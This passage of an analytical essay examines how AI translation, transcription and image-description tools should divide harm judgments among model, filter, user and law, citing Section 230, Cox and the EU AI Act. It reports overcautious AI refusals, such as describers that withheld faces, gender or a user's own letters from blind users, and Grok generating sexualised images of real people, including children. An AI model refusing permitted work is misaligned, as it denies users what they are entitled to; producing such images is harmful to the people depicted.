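One reply to their argument is that a downloaded model has no outer layer. Microsoft can filter what its own servers process, but people who run a copy on their own computers decide whether to add a filter. The copy includes only the safeguards the company trained into it, and further training can weaken those, as Bell and colleagues found when translation examples reduced refusals. Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this. They see the ability to monitor requests as an advantage of keeping models on a company's servers, and they want everyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. That could work for a cloud company, but people who misuse a model on their own laptops are unlikely to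 report themselves.

This reply is weaker for translation than for other tasks, because people could already download translation models that neither refuse nor filter. The lack of an outer layer can also help defenders. *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, an opinion piece from July 2026, describes a cyberattack in which guardrails kept closed models from helping the defenders, and an open model helped instead.

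Developers who use a hosted model may also switch its filters off or never switch them on. Gemini's filters are now off by default. With this default, Google treats safety as largely a property of the model, a view Narayanan and Kapoor reject. In its Model Spec, by contrast, OpenAI leaves the detection of misuse to the system around the model.

Each approach is reasonable if the other layer covers the harms it leaves out. Harmful content can get through when a company trains its model to translate nearly everything because it expects a filter to catch the harmful material, while the developer leaves the filter off because the model is supposed to be safe. *AI safety is sometimes a model property* recommends deciding case by case which layer should handle which harm. Google's fixed protections are one example. They apply to weapons and child exploitation whatever the developer does, and leave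 threats and insults to the model, the developer and the user.

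## How much can be left to the user?

The practical case for leaving the judgment to users is that they usually know why they want a text translated, which neither the model nor the filter around it can reliably determine.

There is also a moral case for leaving the choice to the user. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may restrict an adult's actions only to prevent harm to others. On that view, an adult doesn't need permission to read a violent memoir or an erotic novel, and a company that refuses to translate one is treating the customer like a child.

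A third argument is that users are to blame for how they use a tool's output. If the neighbour in Porto sends his tenant a death threat, he is to blame, whichever tool translated it into English. Nobody blames a dictionary's publisher for a threat someone wrote with its help.

All three arguments have limits. Users know their purpose but can lie about it. Mill's principle didn't cover children, and he wanted the free and undeceived consent of any other people an act affects. Several people can be to blame at once. On Lepora and Goodin's account of complicity, a translator who knows what the neighbour is planning shares in the wrong, and the neighbour is no less guilty for having help.

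### Terms, settings, age checks and bans

The neighbour promised to follow the terms of use when he opened his account, but his tenant was never part of that agreement. If the tenant wanted to complain, he would first have to find out which product the neighbour had used, and a translated text message doesn't show that.

Settings work well when a wrong choice does little harm. In Microsoft Teams, for example, people who turn off the caption filter risk only seeing a swear word on their own screen. Sexual or very violent material is harder to leave to a setting because a child can change the setting as easily as an adult can, so the company has to find out how old its users are.

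OpenAI tries to estimate users' ages so that it can apply stricter rules to minors. In August 2026 it launched ChatGPT for Teens and began enrolling every user it could identify as under 18 (Constantin, *ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). The stricter rules cover self-harm, violence, eating disorders, dangerous activities and explicit sexual or graphic content, according to the technology writer Mike Elgan in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (2026). Parents with linked accounts get alerts in a few high-risk situations but can't read the conversations.

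Elgan objects that OpenAI evidently knows how to make its chatbot less harmful but chooses not to for adults. This objection is weak against letting adults see graphic content, since many have good reasons to want it, but stronger against behaviour they never asked for, such as a chatbot suggesting that it has feelings for them.

The teen rules may also not work as intended. In October, the child-safety group Common Sense Media reported that the promised guardrails failed in its tests (Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*).

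Even rules that worked perfectly could cause problems for translation. A 15-year-old who receives a sexual threat in Polish needs to know what it says at least as much as an adult would. A rule on explicit content should therefore treat material a teenager requests differently from material someone has sent them.

Account bans come last, after a user has done something wrong, and they matter most for the worst material. In November 2026 OpenAI released a tool for detecting child sexual abuse material, along with measures that interrupt harmful behaviour and point people towards help. It presented them as part of its existing work to detect, block and report abuse (OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*).

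Bans are riskier for threats because a pattern of use can mislead. The lawyer in Leeds might translate forty threats from Portuguese into English, all from the same man and perhaps identical to the neighbour's. Software that banned accounts on that pattern alone would ban both the lawyer and the neighbour. A person would have to read the surrounding conversation first, and in both cases it may contain only "translate this".

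### The adult mode that never arrived

OpenAI's plan to let ChatGPT write erotica for adults would have made one of the model's restrictions a setting. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the feature was coming for verified adults and that the aim was to "treat adult users like adults" (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*).

In the post that 404 Media's *ChatGPT’s Hail Mary* quotes, Altman also said that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, and that this made it less useful to many people who had no such problems. This is a good general argument for settings, because a single rule has to suit the most vulnerable user, which makes the tool less useful to everyone else.

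Altman promised the feature for December 2025. It slipped twice, and in March 2026 OpenAI put it on hold indefinitely. Accounts of the reasons differ:

- The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) cites pushback from all three groups.
- The Financial Times, as quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*, reported worries about unhealthy attachments to AI and about minors seeing sexual content.
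- TechSpot reported that OpenAI wanted to concentrate on other products.
- OpenAI also said that it wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026).

In September 2026, ChatGPT's adult-content option still had no launch date, and ChatGPT was still restricting requests for erotica (Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026)).

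The episode shows that such a setting leaves the company with plenty to decide. OpenAI would have been spared judging whether a given story was acceptable, but it would have had to decide who was an adult, and whether an adult who grew attached to the chatbot was still choosing freely. OpenAI also gave commercial reasons, so the episode doesn't prove that such a setting can't work.

The delay to the adult mode matters less for translation. The mode was for writing new erotica, and OpenAI's transformation exception already lets the assistant translate, within limits, an erotic story that the user supplies.

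### What blind users could not find out

Describing a picture is much like translating a text, because both turn something the user already has into a form the user can take in. The American Foundation for the Blind surveyed 1,070 American AI users with disabilities, and its report, *The AI Quagmire* (2026), suggests that AI may be especially helpful for this kind of conversion, such as turning pictures into text.

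Blind people often want to know things that a cautious company would rather leave out. Stangl, Morris and Gurari (2020) asked 28 blind and low-vision people about image descriptions in *Person, Shoes, Tree. Is the Person Naked?* A sighted person would answer the question in the title at a glance.

The dispute with AI companies began in 2023, when Be My Eyes, an app that connects blind people with sighted volunteers, was testing Be My AI, an assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. OpenAI's system sometimes blurred faces or left them out of its descriptions for privacy reasons. In *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023), Be My Eyes called these reasons legitimate but agreed with the users who were frustrated. Without descriptions of faces, these users couldn't easily check their own appearance or enjoy family photos. The company promised to work with OpenAI on a solution.

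Be My Eyes carefully separated describing a face from identifying the person. That seems the right place to draw the line. An app that says the man opposite is smiling and has a beard tells a blind user what everyone else in the room can see. Giving his name would tell the user something most sighted strangers couldn't learn by looking at him, and he may have good reasons to object.

Later complaints were mostly about vagueness. One user interviewed for *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025) said that Be My AI "just said a person" without mentioning whether it was a man or a woman. One of the 21 blind and low-vision people interviewed for *Before, I Asked My Mom, Now I Ask ChatGPT* (Sharma, Ide and colleagues, 2025) complained that overcautious descriptions left out skin tone and gender. The same user wanted the app to say which friend was on the left of a photo and which on the right. This is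 a fairly harmless kind of identification, and an app could offer it by letting users label pictures of people they know.

Filters can also wrongly block descriptions of art. *Speaking images. A novel framework for the automated self-description of artworks* (2025) reports that Meta's Llama model refused to describe a painting of Saint Francis in ecstasy. The paper attributes the refusal to "Ecstasy" also being the name of a drug. Llama suggested using the Italian phrase *in estasi* instead.

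The best measurements come from *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built an app like Be My AI on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 20 blind and low-vision people used it for two weeks. Participants asked 549 follow-up questions that the researchers judged answerable from the photo.

| | All questions | Questions about text in the photo |
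|---|---|---|
| Asked | 549 | 156 |
| App declined to answer | 59 (10.8%) | 28 (17.9%) |
| Answer contained something false | 122 (22.2%) | 54 (34.6%) |

Most of the app's refusals were to questions that involved something sensitive, such as gender or personal details, but it was inconsistent. It refused to tell one participant about gender and eye colour, yet described their own appearance to two others. It read out a whole letter about one man's salary but refused to read similar mail for another. One participant got past the restriction by accident, when a request to describe a man came out as "Discord a man there".

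When text was unreadable, the app gave confident answers instead of declining, and some were wrong about cooking times or the dose of a medicine. It was therefore more cautious with a letter that its owner had every right to read than with a pill bottle, where a mistake could hurt somebody.

GPT-4o is now an old model, and all the participants were experienced users of such apps, so current rates may be quite different. Refusals are likely to remain a problem even after these rates are out of date, because they come from a decision about what blind people are allowed to know.

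That decision deprives them of privacy as well as information. When an app turns people away, they have to ask somebody else, sometimes about things they would rather keep private. Sharma and colleagues interviewed a woman who read her pregnancy test with an AI app because she didn't want to rely on another person for something so personal. Another participant, who trusted AI less than family but more than volunteers, preferred an app for tax documents late at night.

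The pregnancy test also shows a limit of user control. The app identified the test as positive several times, then as negative after more photos. The woman was relieved, but she could not check which answer was right.

Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter (2026) found in *More Than Just Access* that blind users deal with such errors by using AI only for low-stakes tasks and asking a person about medicines or money. They point out that this leaves users to spot the failures and assumes they can tell in advance which questions will matter. The lawyer in Leeds has the same difficulty with a page of Portuguese, since she can choose to have every word translated but can't tell whether the translation is accurate.

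Users can therefore decide what they want described, while the company remains responsible for whether the description is true. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues similarly recommend that apps warn people about sensitive content without blocking it, and show the level of confidence in an answer.

Developers can already use a model's instructions to leave some of these decisions to the user. The prompt in *Guiding Multimodal Large Language Models with Blind and Low Vision People* (2025), adapted from Be My AI's, allows the model to describe adult content and requires it to transcribe text word for word if the user asks. The model's training limits how far it can follow such a prompt.

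### Grok and the people in the photographs

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into the social network X. TechSpot describes it as famous for its "Spicy" mode and looser guardrails. An adult who turns on such a mode to read explicit fiction is choosing their own reading.

Around the start of 2026, users replied to photographs on X and told Grok to show the people in them in bikinis or with less clothing, and Grok posted the results publicly. Thurrott notes that the people in these "nudified" pictures were real and included children.

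Musk first placed the responsibility on users, warning in early January that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. X then limited Grok's image tools on X to paying subscribers, which made users easier to trace but still let them make the pictures. In mid-January X said it had stopped Grok's account on the network from editing images to show real people in revealing clothing, even for paying users.

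Regulators looked at the company as well as its users. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January, and the European Commission opened one on 26 January.

The threat of punishment was a poor safeguard here because punishment came too late. Banning an account doesn't remove the copies other people have made of a picture. The women in the photographs also couldn't change the settings, because the people abusing them controlled those.

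The argument that the author is responsible for the message is weaker here too. Users called this editing, but Grok generated bodies that weren't in the photographs. The user supplied a picture and a short instruction, and the company's model made the harmful part.

X's later rule blocks some harmless requests, such as a man asking how he would look in swimming trunks. He loses little when refused, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept broad refusals of nude images for the same reason.

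### Who gets hurt, and did they agree?

The blind users wanted information mainly for themselves, while the Grok users made something that injured other people. This suggests a rule close to Mill's, that users should decide about content that mainly affects them, but their judgment isn't enough when the content injures someone who never agreed to it.

| Request | Who is mainly affected? | Did they agree? | Can the product tell from the request? |
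|---|---|---|---|
| An adult asks for an erotic story | The user | Yes | Yes, if it knows the user's age |
| A blind woman asks how she looks in a photo | The user | Yes | Usually |
| A tenant has a threat he received translated | The user | Yes | No |
| The neighbour has a threat translated to send | The tenant | No | No |
| Somebody asks for a sexualised edit of a stranger's photo | The stranger | No | Often, though not whether the stranger agreed |
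| Somebody has a secret recording transcribed | The other speakers | No | No |

Applied to threats, the rule sensibly implies that the tenant should get his translation and that the neighbour has no right to help with frightening him. But their requests can be identical, so the product has to treat both men the same way. Translating is better unless the neighbour reveals what he is planning, because a refusal harms the tenant more than it hinders the neighbour, who can still send his threat in Portuguese.

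Private conversations are a harder test. Suppose the witness left her phone recording in the hall while her neighbour shouted at her. He never agreed to the recording, and a transcript may well harm him, because it could help to convict him. If the rule protected everyone who hadn't consented, it would protect him from the evidence of his own threat. It must therefore cover only people who haven't consented and also have a fair claim to object, which he doesn't.

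Suppose a man hides a recorder in the kitchen and has sixty hours of his wife's phone calls transcribed so that he can search them for the address of the friend she plans to stay with. She has every right to object. The transcript harms her in a way the recording alone might not have, because few people would listen to sixty hours of audio to find one address.

A content filter would judge both cases wrongly. It would block the hallway recording, which contains a death threat and a slur, and allow the kitchen recordings, which contain shopping, gossip and a street name. Leaving the judgment to the user doesn't help the wife either, because the user is her husband.

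Meeting software can give some protection by telling everyone on a call that transcription is on, so that they can object or leave. A service that transcribes uploaded files cannot do this, because the conversation is over before the file arrives.

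## Whom does the law hold responsible?

When software contributes to something harmful, the company's legal position under American online speech law depends mostly on what the product added to the user's material. Under American copyright law and the EU's AI Act, the company's position depends largely on what the product is for. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, some companies lose their legal protection once they know about illegal material.

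### Section 230 and translation

Suppose the neighbour in Porto falsely claims online that the witness poisoned his dog, and an American website translates his post into English. Under ordinary libel law, people who repeat a false accusation can be as liable as the person who first made it. Section 230 (*Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*), which Congress passed in 1996, makes an exception for online services. Its main rule is that nobody may treat a service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided, so the witness could sue her neighbour but not the website.

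The exception covers only other people's information. A company loses it for anything the company is responsible for creating or developing, even "in part".

In 1996, Congress listed the kinds of software it wanted to protect, including tools that "translate content". The phrase may have meant converting file formats as much as translating languages, but it covers both. In a 1998 law on online material harmful to children, Congress exempted people who translate someone else's communication "without selection or alteration of the content". Courts blocked that law on free-speech grounds, but its wording implies that a service can translate content without altering it.

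Section 230 also protects companies that restrict material in good faith because they consider it violent, harassing or otherwise objectionable. A transcription service can therefore probably mask a slur or leave it in without much legal risk. Softening is different because a service that changes "kill" to "upset" has written a new sentence. The Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* argues that this protection is for companies moderating somebody else's content, so it would not cover what a company's own model writes.

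The law provides no defence to copyright claims or to federal criminal charges like those against Tarek Mehanna.

### Neutral tools and map pins

The leading case on how much a company can contribute to content is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com*, decided in 2008 by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states. The website made people looking for a housemate choose from set answers about sex, sexual orientation and family status. According to the digital-rights group EFF, the court held that requiring these answers made the company something like a co-developer of them. But a website could keep its protection if it offered "neutral tools", such as an open comment box, even if some users typed discriminatory preferences into it.

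Roommates.com eventually won because the court decided in 2012 that the housing law didn't cover the choice of a roommate, but that decision left the reasoning about neutral tools in place. A classic translation tool is much like the comment box, since it accepts any text and doesn't push anyone to write something illegal.

Another appeal court, the D.C. Circuit, ruled on something closer to translation in *Marshall's Locksmith Service Inc. v. Google, LLC* (2019). Fourteen locksmith companies sued Google and other search engines for showing scam locksmiths in their results. The search engines had turned street addresses from the scammers' web pages into pins on a map. The judges, quoted in Techdirt's *Appeals Court Issues Strong CDA 230 Ruling*, called this a "translation" of other people's information and held that it was still protected.

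The court also limited this protection. According to passages in *D.C. Circuit Issues Sweeping Pro-Section 230 Opinion* (2019), on Eric Goldman's blog, the map pins were protected because they stuck to the scammers' information and the software produced them neutrally. The court left open how far a company could depart from its source, but it rejected the search engines' suggestion that they would be protected even if they had made up the addresses.

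This is close to the distinction between transformation and generation. The table applies it to several outputs, though no court has ruled on most of them.

| Output | Who supplied the harmful part? | Likely Section 230 defence |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate translation of the neighbour's libel | The neighbour | Strong |
| A translation that adds an insult | The software | Weak |
| A transcript in which Whisper invents a killing | The software | Weak |
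| An advert that a user wrote and an AI improved | Possibly both | Uncertain |
| An assistant's own false answer about someone | The software | Weak |

The weak defences in the second and third rows show that a maker's label doesn't by itself make a single-purpose tool safe. If a transcript wrongly shows a speaker accusing a named man of murder, the man can't fairly blame the speaker.

### When the assistant writes the words

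In 2023 Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during a hearing that Section 230 would not protect AI-written poetry or polemics. He said such content goes beyond "picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting" (as quoted in GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*). Those verbs come from the law's list of what protected software does. The next line of that list includes "translate," so Gorsuch's argument would leave an accurate translation protected. Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230, also thinks it won't protect content that ChatGPT creates, according to Reason.

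AI companies can argue that a chatbot only rearranges text that other people wrote. The law professor Eugene Volokh answers that people also rearrange words they have encountered, and that this doesn't excuse them when they libel somebody. He adds that if the company were immune, the victim of an invented accusation might have nobody to sue.

Courts are starting to deal with cases in between. In *Bouck v. Meta*, a judge rejected Facebook's Section 230 defence in March 2026 because its generative AI had allegedly helped to write an advertiser's text. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, contrasts this with *Suddeth*, another case from that month, in which the defence succeeded because the plaintiffs complained about how Facebook's software had promoted content. The court later dismissed *Bouck* because federal securities law barred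 the claims, so nobody proved what the AI had added. The ruling still suggests a legal risk for companies whose assistants polish a user's text instead of just translating it.

The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) that a platform can blur the line between publishing and creating by publishing a transformed version of a user's content. Courts have become more reluctant to accept the Section 230 defence early in AI cases, according to Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026).

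Even a company with a good defence may now have to spend more to use it. In *Roommates.com*, the Ninth Circuit said close cases should be resolved in favour of immunity, to save websites from "death by ten thousand duck-bites". On 10 August 2026, the same court held that Section 230 protects companies from liability but not from being sued, so those that lose an early ruling on it can't appeal immediately. Techdirt criticised the decision, which let more than 3,000 lawsuits against social media companies proceed. A small translation company would find the cost hardest to bear.

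### Is a chatbot's answer speech or a product?

If a chatbot's answer counts as the company's own, the company may argue that the First Amendment protects it as speech. A plaintiff may argue instead that the chatbot is a defective product.

In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida considered both arguments in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a boy who died by suicide after talking to chatbots. The judge declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbots' output as protected speech. She allowed product claims that concerned defects in the app rather than ideas expressed in it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed the ruling.

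By that reasoning, a recogniser that invents sentences during silences looks more like a defective product than one that accurately transcribes a threat.

According to Techdirt, the Regional Court of Munich in Germany went further and treated Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, as Google's own content. It considered Google a direct infringer because the summaries made connections that didn't appear in any of the linked sources. They had falsely linked two publishers to scams after confusing them with other companies, and the court barred Google from repeating the claims. The order is temporary, and other courts may disagree. Courts could also treat a faithful translation differently under the same reasoning, because it makes no new connections.

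A widow is suing OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI argues that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October 2026 the widow replied that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

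### From video recorders to Cox

Copyright owners control translations of their work, so someone who pastes a new novel into a translation tool and posts the result online may infringe copyright. Whether the tool's maker is also liable depends on three Supreme Court cases that weren't about translation.

In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film studios sued the maker of the Betamax video recorder because people used it at home to tape the studios' works from television. The Court sided with Sony because recording a programme to watch later was legal, even though people could also use the machine to copy and sell programmes illegally. In *Grokster* (2005), two companies offered file-sharing software that had lawful uses, but they promoted it as a way to get copyrighted music and films. The Court held that a jury could find them liable for encouraging infringement.

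The U.S. Supreme Court case *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) began when Sony's music business and other record companies sued the internet provider Cox over subscribers who shared music illegally. Over about two years, a firm working for record companies had sent Cox 163,148 notices about such subscribers. Cox cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion.

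On 25 March 2026 the Court ruled for Cox. A service is liable for its users' infringement only if it intended them to infringe, and a copyright owner can prove this in just two ways:

- The company encouraged the infringement.
- The company tailored the service to infringement, so that it has no substantial lawful use.

Knowing that some customers will infringe copyright isn't enough to make a company liable. The law professor Ochoa notes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the Supreme Court majority seemingly abandoned an older test, under which a company could be liable if it knew of an infringement and materially contributed to it.

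Traditional translation tools and general assistants both have many lawful uses, so this rule protects the makers of both unless they encourage piracy. But the rule covers only what users do. If a user gives an assistant only a song's title and it writes out the lyrics, the company may have made the copy itself, which is a separate legal question.

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the new rule was too narrow. Under it, she wrote, a provider could sell a connection to a man who admits that another company cut him off for piracy, without being liable. She would also have allowed claims for aiding and abetting, where a court can sometimes infer intent from very specific knowledge. Her example is someone who gives another person a gun, knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot somebody with it.

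Sotomayor's version is more useful for threats, because *Cox* is about copyright and courts still recognise aiding and abetting elsewhere. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Court rejected a claim that social networks had aided an ISIS attack by hosting the group's posts, because the networks hadn't given those posts special treatment and their link to the attack was too weak. By the same logic, a company isn't aiding the neighbour just because it knows some people translate threats.

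If the neighbour told the assistant he wanted to frighten his tenant, it would be harder to say what the company knows. The model would have received that information, but perhaps no employee would ever read it. Neither *Cox* nor *Twitter* decides whether that counts as the company's knowledge. A classic translation tool avoids the problem because it has no separate place for him to explain his purpose, although he could still put his plan in the text.

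### Purpose in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act applies to companies that sell AI systems or general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Many of the Act's rules depend on a system's "intended purpose", the use the provider intends, as shown by its instructions, advertising and technical documents.

| Role | Example | Main duties |
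|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | The company that trains an assistant's model | Document the model and inform developers who build on it; for the most powerful models, also assess and reduce serious risks |
| Provider of an AI system | The company that sells a translation app under its own name | Depend mostly on the app's purpose |
| Deployer | A police force that uses the app | For high-risk systems, follow the instructions, supervise the system and keep records |
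| Private user | The neighbour | None under the Act |

The first row doesn't normally apply to a company that trains a model only to transcribe speech, because the European Commission doesn't consider such a model general-purpose. The last row shows a gap in the Act, though criminal law still applies to the neighbour.

The strictest duties for AI systems apply to "high-risk" uses, such as assessing the reliability of evidence in a criminal investigation. A system intended for such a use can be exempt from them if it poses no significant risk and, for example, performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a later human assessment. The Act's preamble gives sorting documents into categories as an example of a narrow procedural task, and lists "translation of initial documents" as preparatory work.

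The exemption makes sense when a machine translation is used to find which of 5,000 pages a human translator should read, but less sense when a prosecutor relies on it to decide whether the neighbour made a threat. A translation that softened the neighbour's words could change the outcome, so the company couldn't safely assume that its system poses no significant risk.

The European Parliament and Council amended the Act in July 2026 through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Companies that rely on this exemption must still document their reasons and register the system in a public database, but they have to provide less information. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, objects in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that this will make such systems harder to track.

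A developer can also take on a provider's duties by changing what a system is for. If it turned a general assistant into a tool for judging whether witnesses are reliable, it would become the provider of a high-risk system. Under the amendments, the assistant's original provider must share technical documents with the developer and disclose known limitations and failures, which should include any tendency to soften threats. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

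The Act also requires providers to put a machine-readable mark on text, images, audio and video that their systems generate. This rule has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to older ones since 2 December, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Systems are exempt if they have "an assistive function for standard editing" or don't substantially alter the user's input or its meaning.

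An accurate translation has a good claim to the exemption because it should keep the meaning, even though it changes nearly every word. A translation that softens a death threat into a complaint doesn't have that claim. This distinction would be sensible, but a company can apply it only if it can detect the softening. The Commission has drafted guidelines on these marking duties (Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*), and its final interpretation may differ.

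### Does the Digital Services Act protect either product?

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, limits the liability of three kinds of intermediary. A "mere conduit", such as an internet provider, transmits information without selecting or modifying it. A caching service keeps temporary copies, also without modifying them. A hosting service stores information at a user's request, and loses its protection if it knows about illegal content and doesn't act quickly to remove it.

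None of these definitions mentions translation. Translation and transcription services change the form of what they receive, so they don't fit the first two definitions well. If they store a user's documents or recordings, they can be hosts for those files, and so can an assistant.

It is less clear whether the protection covers output. The Act's preamble connects the protection to neutral, automatic processing of information that users provide, which somewhat helps a company that stores an accurate translation for its user. The preamble excludes information that the company itself provides, which probably includes an assistant's own answer, especially if other courts follow the one in Munich.

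So the Act may protect either product for storing files, but neither is clearly protected for what its model writes. A company without that protection isn't automatically liable, because someone still has to show that it broke a law.

The 2026 amendments also connect the two EU laws by letting the Commission enforce the AI Act directly where an AI system is built into a very large platform or search engine.

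### Tools with only a harmful purpose

A narrow purpose usually makes the maker of a translation tool less responsible, because it limits what the tool can add to the text. But it can make a maker more responsible if the purpose itself is harmful. US federal law bans the sale of devices designed mainly for secretly intercepting conversations. It allows the sale of ordinary voice recorders, even though buyers can use them to record people secretly.

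The EU has now done something similar by banning software that undresses people in photographs. The Commission's November 2025 proposal didn't include the ban. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the Council and Parliament each added one in the months after Grok users had digitally undressed people on X. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

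The ban covers realistic intimate images, video and audio of an identifiable person who hasn't explicitly consented, as well as child sexual abuse material. A company may not sell a system if making this material is the system's intended purpose. Other systems fall under the ban only if both of these are true:

- Making such material is a reasonably foreseeable and repeatable result, and needs no significant technical modification.
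- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse.

The maker of a general image generator can stay within the law by adding good safeguards. The law bans an app made to undress people without their consent, whatever safeguards it has, because of its purpose. An app that makes intimate images of consenting adults needs a reliable way to collect and prove their consent.

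Lawmakers give examples of safeguards at several layers, including refusal training in the model, filters and abuse detection in the product, and restrictions on how people may use it. They expect companies to keep up with the state of the art and to show that the measures work. For models that anyone can download, what counts as a reasonable correction depends partly on how the company released them.

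Whether a business user breaks the ban depends on its own purpose. A company breaks it by getting around a safe image generator's protections to undress somebody in an image. Using an unsafe generator for lawful adverts doesn't break the ban, even if the generator's provider is breaking it.

Under the ban, brightening an existing intimate image, replacing its background or adding a heading doesn't count as manipulation if the change exposes no more of the body and doesn't alter any sexual activity. That exclusion doesn't apply to child sexual abuse material, which has a separate exception for work that national law allows, such as police investigations and safety testing.

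OpenAI's rule is stricter on this point, since its assistant may not transform sexual content involving minors even for the police. The EU ban also uses a definition that covers images and live performances but not written descriptions, so it would not stop a translation service from translating a survivor's written statement into English for a court.
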